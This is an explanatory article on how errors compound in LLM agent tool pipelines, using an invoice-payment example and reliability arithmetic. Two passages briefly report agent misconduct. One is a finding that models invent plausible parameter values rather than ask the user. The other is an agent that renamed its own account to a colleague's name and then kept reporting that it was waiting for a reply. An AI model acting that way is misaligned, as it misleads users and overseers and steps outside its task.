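# How errors compound in planner-driven agent pipelines when one tool is imperfect

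## What is a planner-driven tool pipeline, and in what ways can a tool be imperfect?

A planner-driven tool pipeline is an AI system that completes a task through a sequence of calls to other software. A model called the planner chooses the calls, and later calls use the results of earlier ones. In most current systems, the planner is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and it writes each call as a short piece of structured text. A tool is any component the planner can call for a result or an effect, such as a search engine, a calculator, an image model, a payment system, or another language model. The whole system is usually called an agent.

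In Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang use "agent" only for systems where the model directs its own tool use, and "workflow" for systems where code written in advance fixes the path. Errors spread through both in much the same way, because each step works on the previous step's output. Schluntz and Zhang warn that the autonomy of agents can lead to compounding errors. Error compounding is the fall in end-to-end success (the share of complete runs that reach the required final result) as errors add up over the steps or cause further errors.

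### An invoice and four tool calls

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier. The invoice is a scanned page with a total in euros, and the company pays in dollars. The agent calls a text reader to get the amount, looks up the exchange rate, multiplies the two with a calculator and submits the payment. Each of the first three steps has a step reliability, the probability that it gives a result good enough for the next step when its own input is correct. For simplicity, assume the payment system always pays what the agent tells it to.

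| Step | Step reliability | Correct run | Run with one misread digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reader reads the total | 90% | €1,740.00 | €1,140.00 |
| Rate service returns dollars per euro | 97% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Calculator multiplies | 99% | 1,914.00 dollars | 1,254.00 dollars |
| Payment system pays | always obeys | 1,914.00 dollars | 1,254.00 dollars |

In the right-hand column, the text reader misreads a 7 as a 1. The rate is correct and the calculator multiplies correctly, but the payment goes through 660 dollars short. The log shows four successful calls, and nobody learns of the error until the supplier complains.

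The percentages are invented, but the first is realistic. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of how well text readers preserve the key facts in financial documents, reports accuracies of 96.92%, 91.91% and 86.19% for three specialised readers. The slip is realistic too. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), one of those readers, GLM-OCR, misread a shipping document's total of 426,370.00 dollars as 420,370.00.

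The four calls form a small graph rather than a straight line. The rate service uses the currency but not the amount, so the misread digit doesn't affect the rate and only causes an error at the multiplication. If the reader had misread the currency symbol, the rate would have been wrong too. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort tools by their place in such a graph: source tools fetch information, processor tools transform it, and action tools change something in the outside world. Here the reader and the rate service are sources, the calculator is a processor and the payment system is an action tool. Until the payment system runs, a wrong number has no effect outside the pipeline, and the agent could still discard it.

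### Planning all at once or one step at a time

In whole-plan planning, the planner writes the complete sequence of calls before any of them runs. For the invoice, the plan would contain all four calls, with a placeholder such as "the result of step 1" where the amount belongs. In step-by-step planning, the planner chooses each call after seeing the result of the previous one.

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, put the difference in symbols. Write π for the planner, q for the user's request, a for a tool call and o for its result. Whole-plan planning draws the entire plan from the request alone:

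(a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(q)

Step-by-step planning draws each call from the request and everything that has happened so far:

a_t ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

A whole-plan planner can also replan. If step k fails, it writes a new plan from q and the results up to o_k, the same information a step-by-step planner would have at that point. The two designs then differ only in when the planner receives the results. On questions over structured databases and Wikipedia, Otani and colleagues found that whole-plan planning with replanning matched the accuracy of step-by-step planning and used a third to a half of the tokens (the units of text a model processes and users pay for).

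*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems less favorable to whole plans. All twelve models tested did worse at writing a complete plan than at choosing the next one to three calls. GPT-5 produced correct whole plans in 74.5% of cases and correct next steps in 77.4%, while the older GPT-4o did so in 19.5% and 57.6%. But a judge model graded the plans as written, with no chance to run and repair them, and a complete plan has more places to go wrong than a single step. The results are compatible if much of the weakness of whole plans is in the first draft and replanning makes up for it.

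That repair depends on a trigger, however. In the database tests of Otani and colleagues, replanning began when a tool returned no valid result. "€1,140.00" is a valid result, so a whole-plan planner with this trigger would continue to the payment. A step-by-step planner would receive the figure before making the next call, but that may not help, since 1,140 doesn't look wrong by itself.

### Loud and silent errors

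A loud error is visible when it happens, for instance through an error message or a timeout. A silent error is a wrong result that looks like a normal one. If the rate service times out, the agent has no rate to multiply by, and the likely result is a late payment. The misread digit costs 660 dollars because every later step can use it.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately introduced both loud and silent faults. Three were loud: a timeout, a tool missing from the list, and a call rejected as if one of its parameters had been renamed. The silent fault let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 per cent or dropping an item from a list. The invoice error, at about 34 per cent, falls within that range. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the loud cases and 58.8% of the silent ones. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026),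 a test of long tool sequences, agents never passed an error message as input to a later call, but they did use silently wrong values as evidence.

In *RITE*, a benchmark made from the working processes of an e-commerce business, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a silent error more tightly, as a result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, fits the format the caller expects and carries no failure signal. Their list of such errors includes a neighbouring product category, a category that is too broad or too narrow, a similar but different company, and a value that used to be right. Last month's exchange rate would be an example of the last. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their tests because, they argue, an agent cannot recognise one without dated evidence to compare it with.

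Other silent errors can be detected from the tool's own output. When GLM-OCR got the shipping total wrong, it correctly read the same amount where the document spelled it out in words, so comparing the two would have exposed the mistake. An agent that looks only at the number can't make that comparison.

### Bad inputs and bad tools

The dollar figure in the invoice run is wrong from the third step onward. The calculator worked correctly, though someone reading the log backwards from the payment would reach it first. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), a paper on silent tool errors, names three conditions for a correct result: the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works correctly. A text reader can fail on the first condition because the scan is blurry, or on the third because it misreads a sharp page. The second condition fails when, for example,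 nothing specifies whether the rate service should use the rate on the invoice date or the payment date.

For calculators, their overview of tool errors lists only input failures and leaves the column for the tool's own errors empty. So the 1% of failures at the invoice's third step would mostly come from incorrect input, such as a decimal comma in place of a point. Some of these would produce a visible error, because software tends to reject malformed input, but it accepts input that has the right form and the wrong content.

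The right fix depends on where the error came from. A better scan or a corrected call fixes a bad input, while a bad tool has to be improved or replaced. The calculator would return 1,254 every time it was called with 1,140.

### Errors that a second try corrects, and errors that it repeats

Some errors are random, such as network faults, and repeating the same call may well give the right result. A text reader built on a language model can also give different readings of the same image if it picks its output partly by chance. Systematic errors recur on every try because something about the input causes them. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a benchmark of receipts and invoices, lists confusion between similar digits, such as 1 and 7, among the typical errors of one model. If a reader mistakes a 7 in a certain typeface for a 1, it will make the same mistake on each retry, and the matching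 answers will look like confirmation.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues use a related distinction in their tests, between transient and permanent faults. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, so a retry is enough, while a permanent fault forces the agent to find another route or stop. Either kind can be loud or silent, which gives four combinations. A retry would fix a silent transient fault, but the agent has no obvious reason to retry.

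Systematic errors can also make a single reliability figure misleading. Suppose one scan in five is faint, and the text reader gets 98% of crisp scans right but only 58% of faint ones. Its average accuracy is 90%, as in the example, but the risk of error is 2% for a crisp invoice and 42% for a faint one. Here, "tool limits" means the boundary between inputs on which a tool works well enough and inputs on which it does not. A planner with information about this boundary could send the faint scans to a different reader.

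### Wrong results and degraded ones

A result can also be usable but worse than it should be. If the true exchange rate were 1.1004 and the service rounded it to 1.10, the payment would be 70 cents short, which is harmless in a budget forecast and perhaps a nuisance in the accounts. Sun, Min and colleagues call an error critical when d(o, o*) > ε, where o is the tool's result, o* is the ideal result, d is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold beyond which the final task suffers. In their example, a household robot sent to handle a tomato fails if it mistakes the tomato for an apple, but an error about the bread nearby may not matter.

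So the same output can be good enough for one next step and useless for another, and a step's reliability can only be defined by what the next step needs. General accuracy scores can hide this. For example, a page with one wrong digit overlaps almost perfectly with the true text. *FinCriticalED* found that text readers with high overall overlap scores did not necessarily get the financial facts right.

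Degraded results can lead to wrong ones later in the pipeline. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, counts incomplete, transformed or ambiguous results as silent failures when nothing warns the user or the agent about the limitation. When a database returns only some of its records, the error is fairly mild, but it grows if an agent treats the partial list as the complete evidence. The audit calls this silent amplification.

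### The planner's own mistakes

The payment can be wrong even when every tool works, because the planner might ask for the subtotal instead of the amount due, request the exchange rate in the wrong direction, or file the payment before converting the currency. Participants in a workshop behind *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US standards agency NIST, discussed how to classify tools by reliability. They treated whether a given model can use a tool consistently as a separate question from whether the tool itself is reliable.

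Sun, Wang and colleagues sort planning mistakes into six categories: misunderstanding the goal, stopping early or leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint, faulty logic such as an impossible order of steps, misunderstanding what a tool does, and inventing facts. Their whole-plan tests run no tools, so tools can't have caused the errors in those tests. Faulty logic appeared in 6.3% of GPT-5's plans and 36.4% of GPT-4o's. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters rather than ask the user.

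Planner errors are hard to separate from tool errors when a planner sends a faint scan to a reader that cannot handle faint scans. The reader produced the wrong digit, but the planner chose that reader. It seems fair to attribute the error to the planner only if it had access to information about the reader's limits.

### Image restoration as a test setting

Image restoration is easier to experiment on than payments, because an agent can try several sequences of tools on the same photograph to see which works best, but it can't pay the same invoice six times. The task is to repair a damaged photograph using separate models that remove noise, rain, haze or blur. Each model takes an image and returns an image, so a planner can chain them in any order. The errors are mostly silent and partial, since a model that removes haze badly still returns a picture.

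Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems*, collected three to six models as tools for each of eight kinds of damage. They applied 16 mixtures of two or three kinds of damage to each of 100 images, producing 1,600 damaged images. On 160 of these, they ran the tools in every possible order, which takes few runs because two tools allow only two orders and three allow six. They had a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, judge whether each restoration had succeeded. They kept the other 1,440 images for testing.

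The researchers had damaged the images themselves, so they also had the clean originals for comparison. A common score for that comparison is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), where MAX is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the restored and original pixels. A higher score is better. Such a score can also be the reward for training a planner by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

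Image restoration can partly succeed, and PSNR gives a slightly hazy picture partial credit, whereas the supplier in the invoice example has either received the right amount or not. To classify a restoration as a success or a failure, researchers must add a threshold or a judge. Zhu, Gu and colleagues chose a judge because they couldn't tell from a quality score alone whether a particular kind of damage was gone.

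## How does one weak tool lower the success of the whole sequence?

The invoice agent pays the right amount only if the text reader, the rate service and the calculator all get their part right. If an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a correct payment is the product of the step reliabilities:

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.864

The payment system always obeys, so it adds a factor of 1. About 14 payments in 100 go wrong, and the text reader misreads 10 of those invoices. For n steps with reliabilities p₁ to pₙ, the product rule is:

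P(all steps correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Reliability engineers call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb. It applies to any system that fails as soon as one part fails, whether the parts run in sequence or in parallel, as the text reader and the rate service partly do. Such a system can be less reliable than its weakest part. The agent's weakest part works 90% of the time, but the agent as a whole succeeds only 86.4% of the time.

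Three fairly reliable steps lower the chance of success only a little, but a long run of them can lower it a lot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 99% of its steps right. Its chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps.

| Step reliability | 10 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct | Steps at which success falls below half |
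|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 693 |

For small error rates, the number in the last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows runs about ten times as long with the same odds of success.

Under the product rule, a weak tool lowers the success rate by the same amount wherever it comes in the sequence, because the order of the factors doesn't change the product. If the text reader were right 99% of the time and the calculator 90%, the agent would still succeed in 86.4% of cases. Any extra harm from an early position must have another cause. For example, an early result might be just good enough to count as correct but still make the next tool less reliable.

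### Which tool to improve

Raising the reliability pᵢ of the tool at step i by a small amount Δ raises end-to-end success by Δ × P / pᵢ, where P is the current end-to-end success rate. The gain is larger when pᵢ is lower, so a given improvement helps most at the weakest tool.

| Tool improved | One percentage point better | Error rate halved | Made perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reader (90%) | 87.4% | 91.2% | 96.0% |
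| Rate service (97%) | 87.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Calculator (99%) | 87.3% | 86.9% | 87.3% |

In the invoice example, raising any one tool's success rate by a percentage point improves the agent's success rate by almost the same amount. The difference becomes large only when one tool is much worse than the rest. If one tool works half the time and another is nearly perfect, an extra point for the weaker tool helps the agent about twice as much. The better reason to start with the text reader is that it has more room to improve. Even if the other two tools were perfect, the agent would succeed only 90% of the time.

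How often the agent calls a tool also matters. A calculator that is right 99% of the time and runs ten times in one task multiplies the chance of success by 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, which lowers it about as much as a single call to the text reader. An accurate tool can therefore be the weak point of a pipeline if the agent calls it often.

### When errors are not independent

The multiplication so far assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, but old invoices can cause errors at two steps. The text reader can misread their faded print, and the rate service may not have exchange rates from that long ago. Both tools then tend to fail on the same invoices, so multiplying 0.90 by 0.97 counts some of those failures twice.

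A product still gives the exact answer if each factor is the right one. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all correct) = P(1 correct) × P(2 correct, given 1 correct) × P(3 correct, given 1 and 2 correct) × …

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for multi-step reasoning. If each step has at least probability p of being right after any correct sequence of earlier steps, a run of N steps is right with probability at least p^N, even if the steps depend on one another. The steps need to be independent only when someone tests each tool separately, over all kinds of input, and multiplies the scores. Most people would do it this way because tool scores usually come from separate benchmarks.

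Even then, the separate scores limit what the answer can be. In 100 invoices, the text reader spoils 10, the rate service 3 and the calculator 1. If no two tools ever spoil the same invoice, 14 payments fail. If the rate service and the calculator go wrong only on invoices that the text reader has already misread, 10 fail. With εᵢ = 1 − pᵢ for the error rate of step i, the limits are:

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) ≤ P(all steps correct) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

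If the invoice agent cannot recover from errors, its success rate is between 0.86 and 0.90. The upper limit is the success rate of the weakest tool, which the agent reaches when all errors fall on the same cases. If errors are independent, the success rate is 0.864, close to the lower limit, because rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

In a short pipeline of good tools, it hardly matters whether failures at different steps are related. But with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the success rate of the whole run can be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the failures are related. It is 36.6% if they are independent. With a range that wide, the tools' separate scores are very little help in predicting how often the whole run will succeed.

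### Do correlated errors make long runs fail faster?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and argue that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They blame positive correlation between errors: "a confused agent tends to stay confused". Their appendix takes T steps with error rate ε, assumes a covariance of ρε² between the failures of any two steps, and derives an upper bound:

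P(all correct) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

Two steps are enough to test this. If each step fails 10% of the time and the covariance between their failures is 0.01, so that ρ = 1, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.02. The probabilities of the other outcomes can be calculated from this and the 10% failure rates.

| Errors in the run | Independent steps | Positively correlated steps |
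|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| One | 18% | 16% |
| Two | 1% | 2% |

The bound is exp(−0.21), or about 0.811. Correlation between errors raises the true probability of an error-free run to 0.82, which is above both the bound and the 0.81 that independent errors would give.

The mistake is in the last step of the derivation. Correlation increases the variance of the number of errors, as the appendix shows, but the average is 0.2 in both columns. Because the average is the same, correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

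With more than two steps, the correlation between pairs of errors isn't enough to determine whether success is above or below the product rule's prediction, because overlaps among three or more errors also count. But in the most natural case, a mix of easy and hard tasks that each have a constant error rate per step, success is never lower than the product computed from the average error rate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 2% error rate per step. The average error rate is 1%, so the product rule predicts 36.6% success over 100 steps. Actual success is the average of 100% for easy tasks and 13.3% for hard ones, or 56.6%.

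Khanal and colleagues quote a result from another benchmark, τ-bench, that has the same pattern. GPT-4o completed 61% of its customer-service tasks in a single attempt, and 25% when it had to succeed at the same task eight times in a row. If each attempt independently had a 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 1.9% of the time, by the same arithmetic that applies to steps within a run. The actual rate is higher because the model tends to fail on the same tasks each time and reliably completes others.

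Khanal and colleagues also measured success on tasks of different lengths, treating a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the product rule predicts 33.0% for long ones, but the model completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 28.6%. Across all ten models, six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted on long ones. Some of these gaps are within the margin of error. Where success fell faster than predicted, a simpler explanation than correlation is that the longer tasks also had harder steps.

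### What happens after an error

An agent that makes one error can become more likely to make another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this effect by checking each reasoning step as language models solved puzzles that require keeping track of a changing arrangement, such as sorting a list by swapping neighbours. The error rate was 0.031 after a correct step and 0.089 after a wrong one, a ratio of 2.87. These were reasoning steps rather than tool calls, so the ratio may be different in agent pipelines.

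However, the higher rate can't reduce the chance of an error-free run, because every step in such a run follows a correct one and the 0.089 rate never applies. Over 20 steps, the chance of no error is 0.969²⁰, or 53.3%. Using the overall error rate, which settles at about 0.033 with these numbers, ignores the order of events and gives 51.2%, which is slightly too low. Guo and colleagues likewise say of their own measurement that positive dependence would raise the chance of survival.

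After a mistake, the agent struggles to recover because it has to notice and repair the mistake while being more likely to make another. Even a step with no new mistake doesn't help it recover if that step uses the earlier wrong result, as the calculator did with the misread total.

Wang and colleagues collect similar findings from agents that use tools. SWE-agent, a coding agent then running on GPT-4, had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a successful edit, but that chance fell to 57.2% after a failed edit. In another set of runs, one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would also depart from it.

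Hard tasks may explain part of this, since they can cause both the earlier failure and the later one. In an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, Sinha and others controlled for this by inserting wrong results into the history of a model that already had the knowledge and plan it needed. The model's later accuracy still fell. Errors therefore do seem to cause further errors, but it is unclear how much of the drop in the coding agent's success this explains.

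### A model with recovery

Measuring how much recovery matters requires a model in which a run can go wrong and later recover. Wang and colleagues use one with three states. A run is clean when everything it relies on is correct. It is contaminated when it contains an error the agent can still repair, such as a misread total before the payment is made. It has failed when the error can no longer be undone.

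At every step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. If c is the share of clean runs and x the share of contaminated ones, the shares after the next step are:

c′ = (1 − q)c + rx

x′ = qc + (1 − r − b)x

Wang and colleagues use q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration. If r = 0.25 and all runs start clean, 97% are clean and 3% are contaminated after one step. After two steps, the clean share is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.03, or 94.84%, while 5.01% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. The table extends this calculation to 20 and 100 steps for several recovery rates.

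| Recovery rate r | Clean after 20 steps | Clean or contaminated after 20 | Clean after 100 steps | Clean or contaminated after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 82% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 86% | 23% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 88% | 36% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 92% | 58% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 95% | 73% | 77% |

If a run must end with a correct result, as a payment must, only the clean columns count as success. Without recovery, the clean share is 0.97 raised to the number of steps, by the product rule. A 25% chance of repair at each step (r = 0.25) raises success over 100 steps from 5% to 58%, while new errors still occur at a rate of 3%. Even a 5% chance (r = 0.05) raises success slightly more than halving the error rate without recovery, which would give 22%.

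Recovery slows the compounding, but success still declines exponentially. If a contaminated run recovers with probability r = 0.25 and fails with probability b = 0.05, it is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so about one error in six is fatal. In the long run, the agent loses about 0.46% of its surviving runs per step, compared with about 3% without recovery.

If contamination never became permanent (b = 0), the clean share would settle at r/(r + q), or 89%, and stay there. That condition roughly holds for an agent that only edits a draft, but not for one that sends payments.

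The model probably overstates recovery because it gives an old error the same chance of repair as a new one, although an old error may have spread to several later results. The value of r may also often be low in practice, since no response to an error fully removed it in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. But a sample of failures excludes the runs in which recovery worked, so we can't use it to estimate r.

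### Does compounding doom long tasks?

Some people conclude from the product rule that AI systems built on language models can't do long tasks. Yann LeCun made a well-known version of this argument in 2023 about models that generate text one token at a time. If each token has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Replacing tokens with tool calls gives the product rule.

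The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the agent can't recover and the error rate e stays roughly constant. The three-state model shows how much changes if the agent can recover. The best evidence on whether e stays constant comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR defines a task's length as the time human experts take to do it. For each AI agent, METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however quickly the agent itself works.

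These horizons have grown fast. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's newest results are in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

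The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that long. The November update added longer ones. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

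LeCun's formula is consistent with this growth if the per-step error rate e keeps falling. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% means that the chance of completing the whole sequence falls below half at 139 steps instead of 69. Compounding makes long tasks hard at a fixed error rate, but it also means that small gains in reliability make much longer tasks feasible.

The philosopher Toby Ord took METR's data as evidence of just such a process in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of human-equivalent work, given that it hasn't failed yet. A long task would then be a long chain of subtasks, any of which can sink it. For a task of length t and an agent with a 50% horizon of h,

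P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

On this reading, the horizon is a half-life, and it determines the success rate at every other task length. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, 90% of the time on tasks of about 6 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. A company that needs 99% reliability would therefore get far less from such an agent than the 40-hour figure suggests. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, all very short.

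A constant hazard gives a good rough curve, but it seems to be wrong about individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If all tasks of the same length carried the same hazard, fewer than 7% of these tasks would show six successes, and fewer than 5% would show six failures. Much of the decline with length therefore comes from differences between tasks, because longer ones more often contain something the model can't do at all. Another attempt won't help with those, and length alone wouldn't have made GPT-5 fail the tasks it always completed.

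The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length take 15 to 25. The average score, which includes credit for partial completion, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

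The error rate per step can also change within a run. In the puzzles of Guo and colleagues, the error rate that best fits GPT-4o starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Success then drops to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 35 steps at a constant 2%. When the model could hand the tracking to a program, its accuracy fell only from 94.2% on puzzles of up to 10 steps to 82.3% on those of more than 50. Without the program, it fell from 87.5% to 6.6%. A reliable tool can therefore remove much of the compounding that the planner would cause by itself.

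The long time horizons METR reports come mostly from tasks whose results a program can check. In the November update, models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Differences in how easily agents can recover from errors may explain part of this gap. A coding agent can find its own mistake by running the tests, but no test fails when a research question is badly chosen or a text reader misreads a digit.

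## How does a poor early result harm the tools that follow?

The product rule treats every result as either right or wrong and assumes that a tool given a right input does as well as it did in testing, so under this rule a tool's position makes no difference. In practice, position can matter, because a result can be right but poor and an agent can sometimes repair a wrong one. Most effects of position make early errors worse than late ones, but an early error also leaves the agent more time to recover.

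### Unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the invoice agent gains a new first step, a tool that cleans up the scan before the text reader runs. As before, the text reader gets 98% of crisp pages right and 58% of faint ones. If one page in five is still faint after cleaning, its overall accuracy is 90%. Then an update makes the cleaning tool worse, and two pages in five come out faint. The text reader's accuracy drops to

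0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.82

although nobody has touched the text reader. In general, a tool's step reliability is an average over the kinds of input it gets:

p = Σₖ P(input is of kind k) × P(correct result on kind k)

The tool determines only the second factor, because the first depends on the tools before it. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about systems of trained models. Changing an early model changes the inputs to later ones, even if developers keep the same test cases. A tool's benchmark score can therefore stop applying when an earlier tool changes, even if the tool itself stays the same.

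This kind of harm occurs only when a later tool uses the poor result. If the agent cleaned the scan last, to file a legible copy, a faint page would just make the copy slightly worse. In image restoration the effect can be severe, since leftover noise can make a haze-removal tool fail.

### One wrong value in several places

The agent uses the invoice's total once, in the multiplication, but it might use the currency three times, to look up the rate, label the payment and choose the bank account. When a payment is either right or wrong, the number of uses makes little difference, because one wrong input is enough to make the payment wrong. Reusing a wrong value does more damage in systems that compare or combine several results, because those results can all contain the same error and agree with one another.

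Yu, Lu and colleagues measured something close to this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026). They gave groups of language-model agents questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and inserted an error into either the input that all the agents shared or the input of just one. They tried six ways of organising the group, including a plain sequence, a vote and a debate. On average, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4. When only one agent received the error, the other agents' correct inputs probably outweighed it.

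How the agents were connected also mattered. With the shared error, one model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback. The experiment varied how many agents received an error, but not how early it arrived. It supports a claim about early tools only to the extent that their results spread more widely than those of later tools, which is likely in most pipelines but not all.

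### Hidden errors and wasted work

Right after the text reader runs, anyone can find the misread digit by comparing the output with the page. Two steps later, the agent has a figure of 1,254.00 dollars, which appears nowhere on the invoice, so someone checking it would first have to undo the conversion. Each step that transforms a wrong value makes its source harder to trace, and later checks may miss the error.

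An early error also wastes the work done after it. Wang and colleagues, whose three-state recovery model appeared in the previous section, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The planner made this mistake, but a wrong address from a staff directory could have had the same result.

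Wasted steps lower the success rate when the agent has a limited budget. For example, an agent may have 30 steps to complete a task that needs 20. If it discovers at the end that step 18 went wrong, it can redo three steps and finish after 23. If the same error happened at step 4 and was also discovered at the end, the agent would have to redo 17 steps, for a total of 37, and would run out of steps before finishing.

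### More time for repair

An error in the last step leaves no time for a correction, while an error in the first leaves the whole run. The three-state model includes this effect. In the example from the previous section, a contaminated run had a 25% chance of repair at each step (r = 0.25) and a 5% chance of becoming unrepairable (b = 0.05). Leaving aside any new errors, the chance that the agent repairs the error within m steps is

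r / (r + b) × (1 − (1 − r − b)ᵐ)

The middle column below shows this. The right-hand column uses the same assumptions, except that the chance of repair halves with every step because the error spreads into other results and becomes harder to trace.

| Steps left after the error | Repaired, constant chance | Repaired, chance halves each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 34% |
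| 5 | 69% | 40% |
| 10 | 81% | 40% |
| 20 | 83% | 40% |

If the chance of repairing an error stays constant over time, early errors are clearly milder than late ones. But if errors become harder to repair with age, the extra time to repair an early error helps very little after the first few steps, and the wasted work and reuse of wrong values could easily make early errors worse. Whether early errors are worse overall therefore depends on how fast the chance of repair falls, and nobody seems to have measured that for tool errors.

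### Experiments that vary the position of a fault

*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) directly tested how the position of an error affects accuracy in reasoning without tools. The study inserted wrong numbers at different steps in the solutions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to school mathematics problems. A wrong number at step 2 lowered accuracy by 14.64%, and one at the fourth and last step lowered it by 51.69%. The paper attributes this to models becoming committed to a line of reasoning and losing the capacity to correct themselves. A simpler explanation is that a mistake in the last line goes straight into the answer, whereas after a mistake at step 2 the model still has the original problem and several lines in which to catch it.

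That advantage is smaller in a tool pipeline. A calculator has no access to the invoice, so it can't detect a misread total. Only the planner could detect the error, and only if it checks the invoice again.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) report the closest test with agents in *The Cost of Failure*. They used the model Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A quarter or half of the way through a run, they inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages into the agent's history, without changing the state of the household or the number of actions left. For comparison, they also inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

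| Turns inserted | Failures, at a quarter | Failures, at half | Neutral text, at a quarter | Neutral text, at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −4.3 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −6.0 | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −8.8 | −5.6 | −5.9 |

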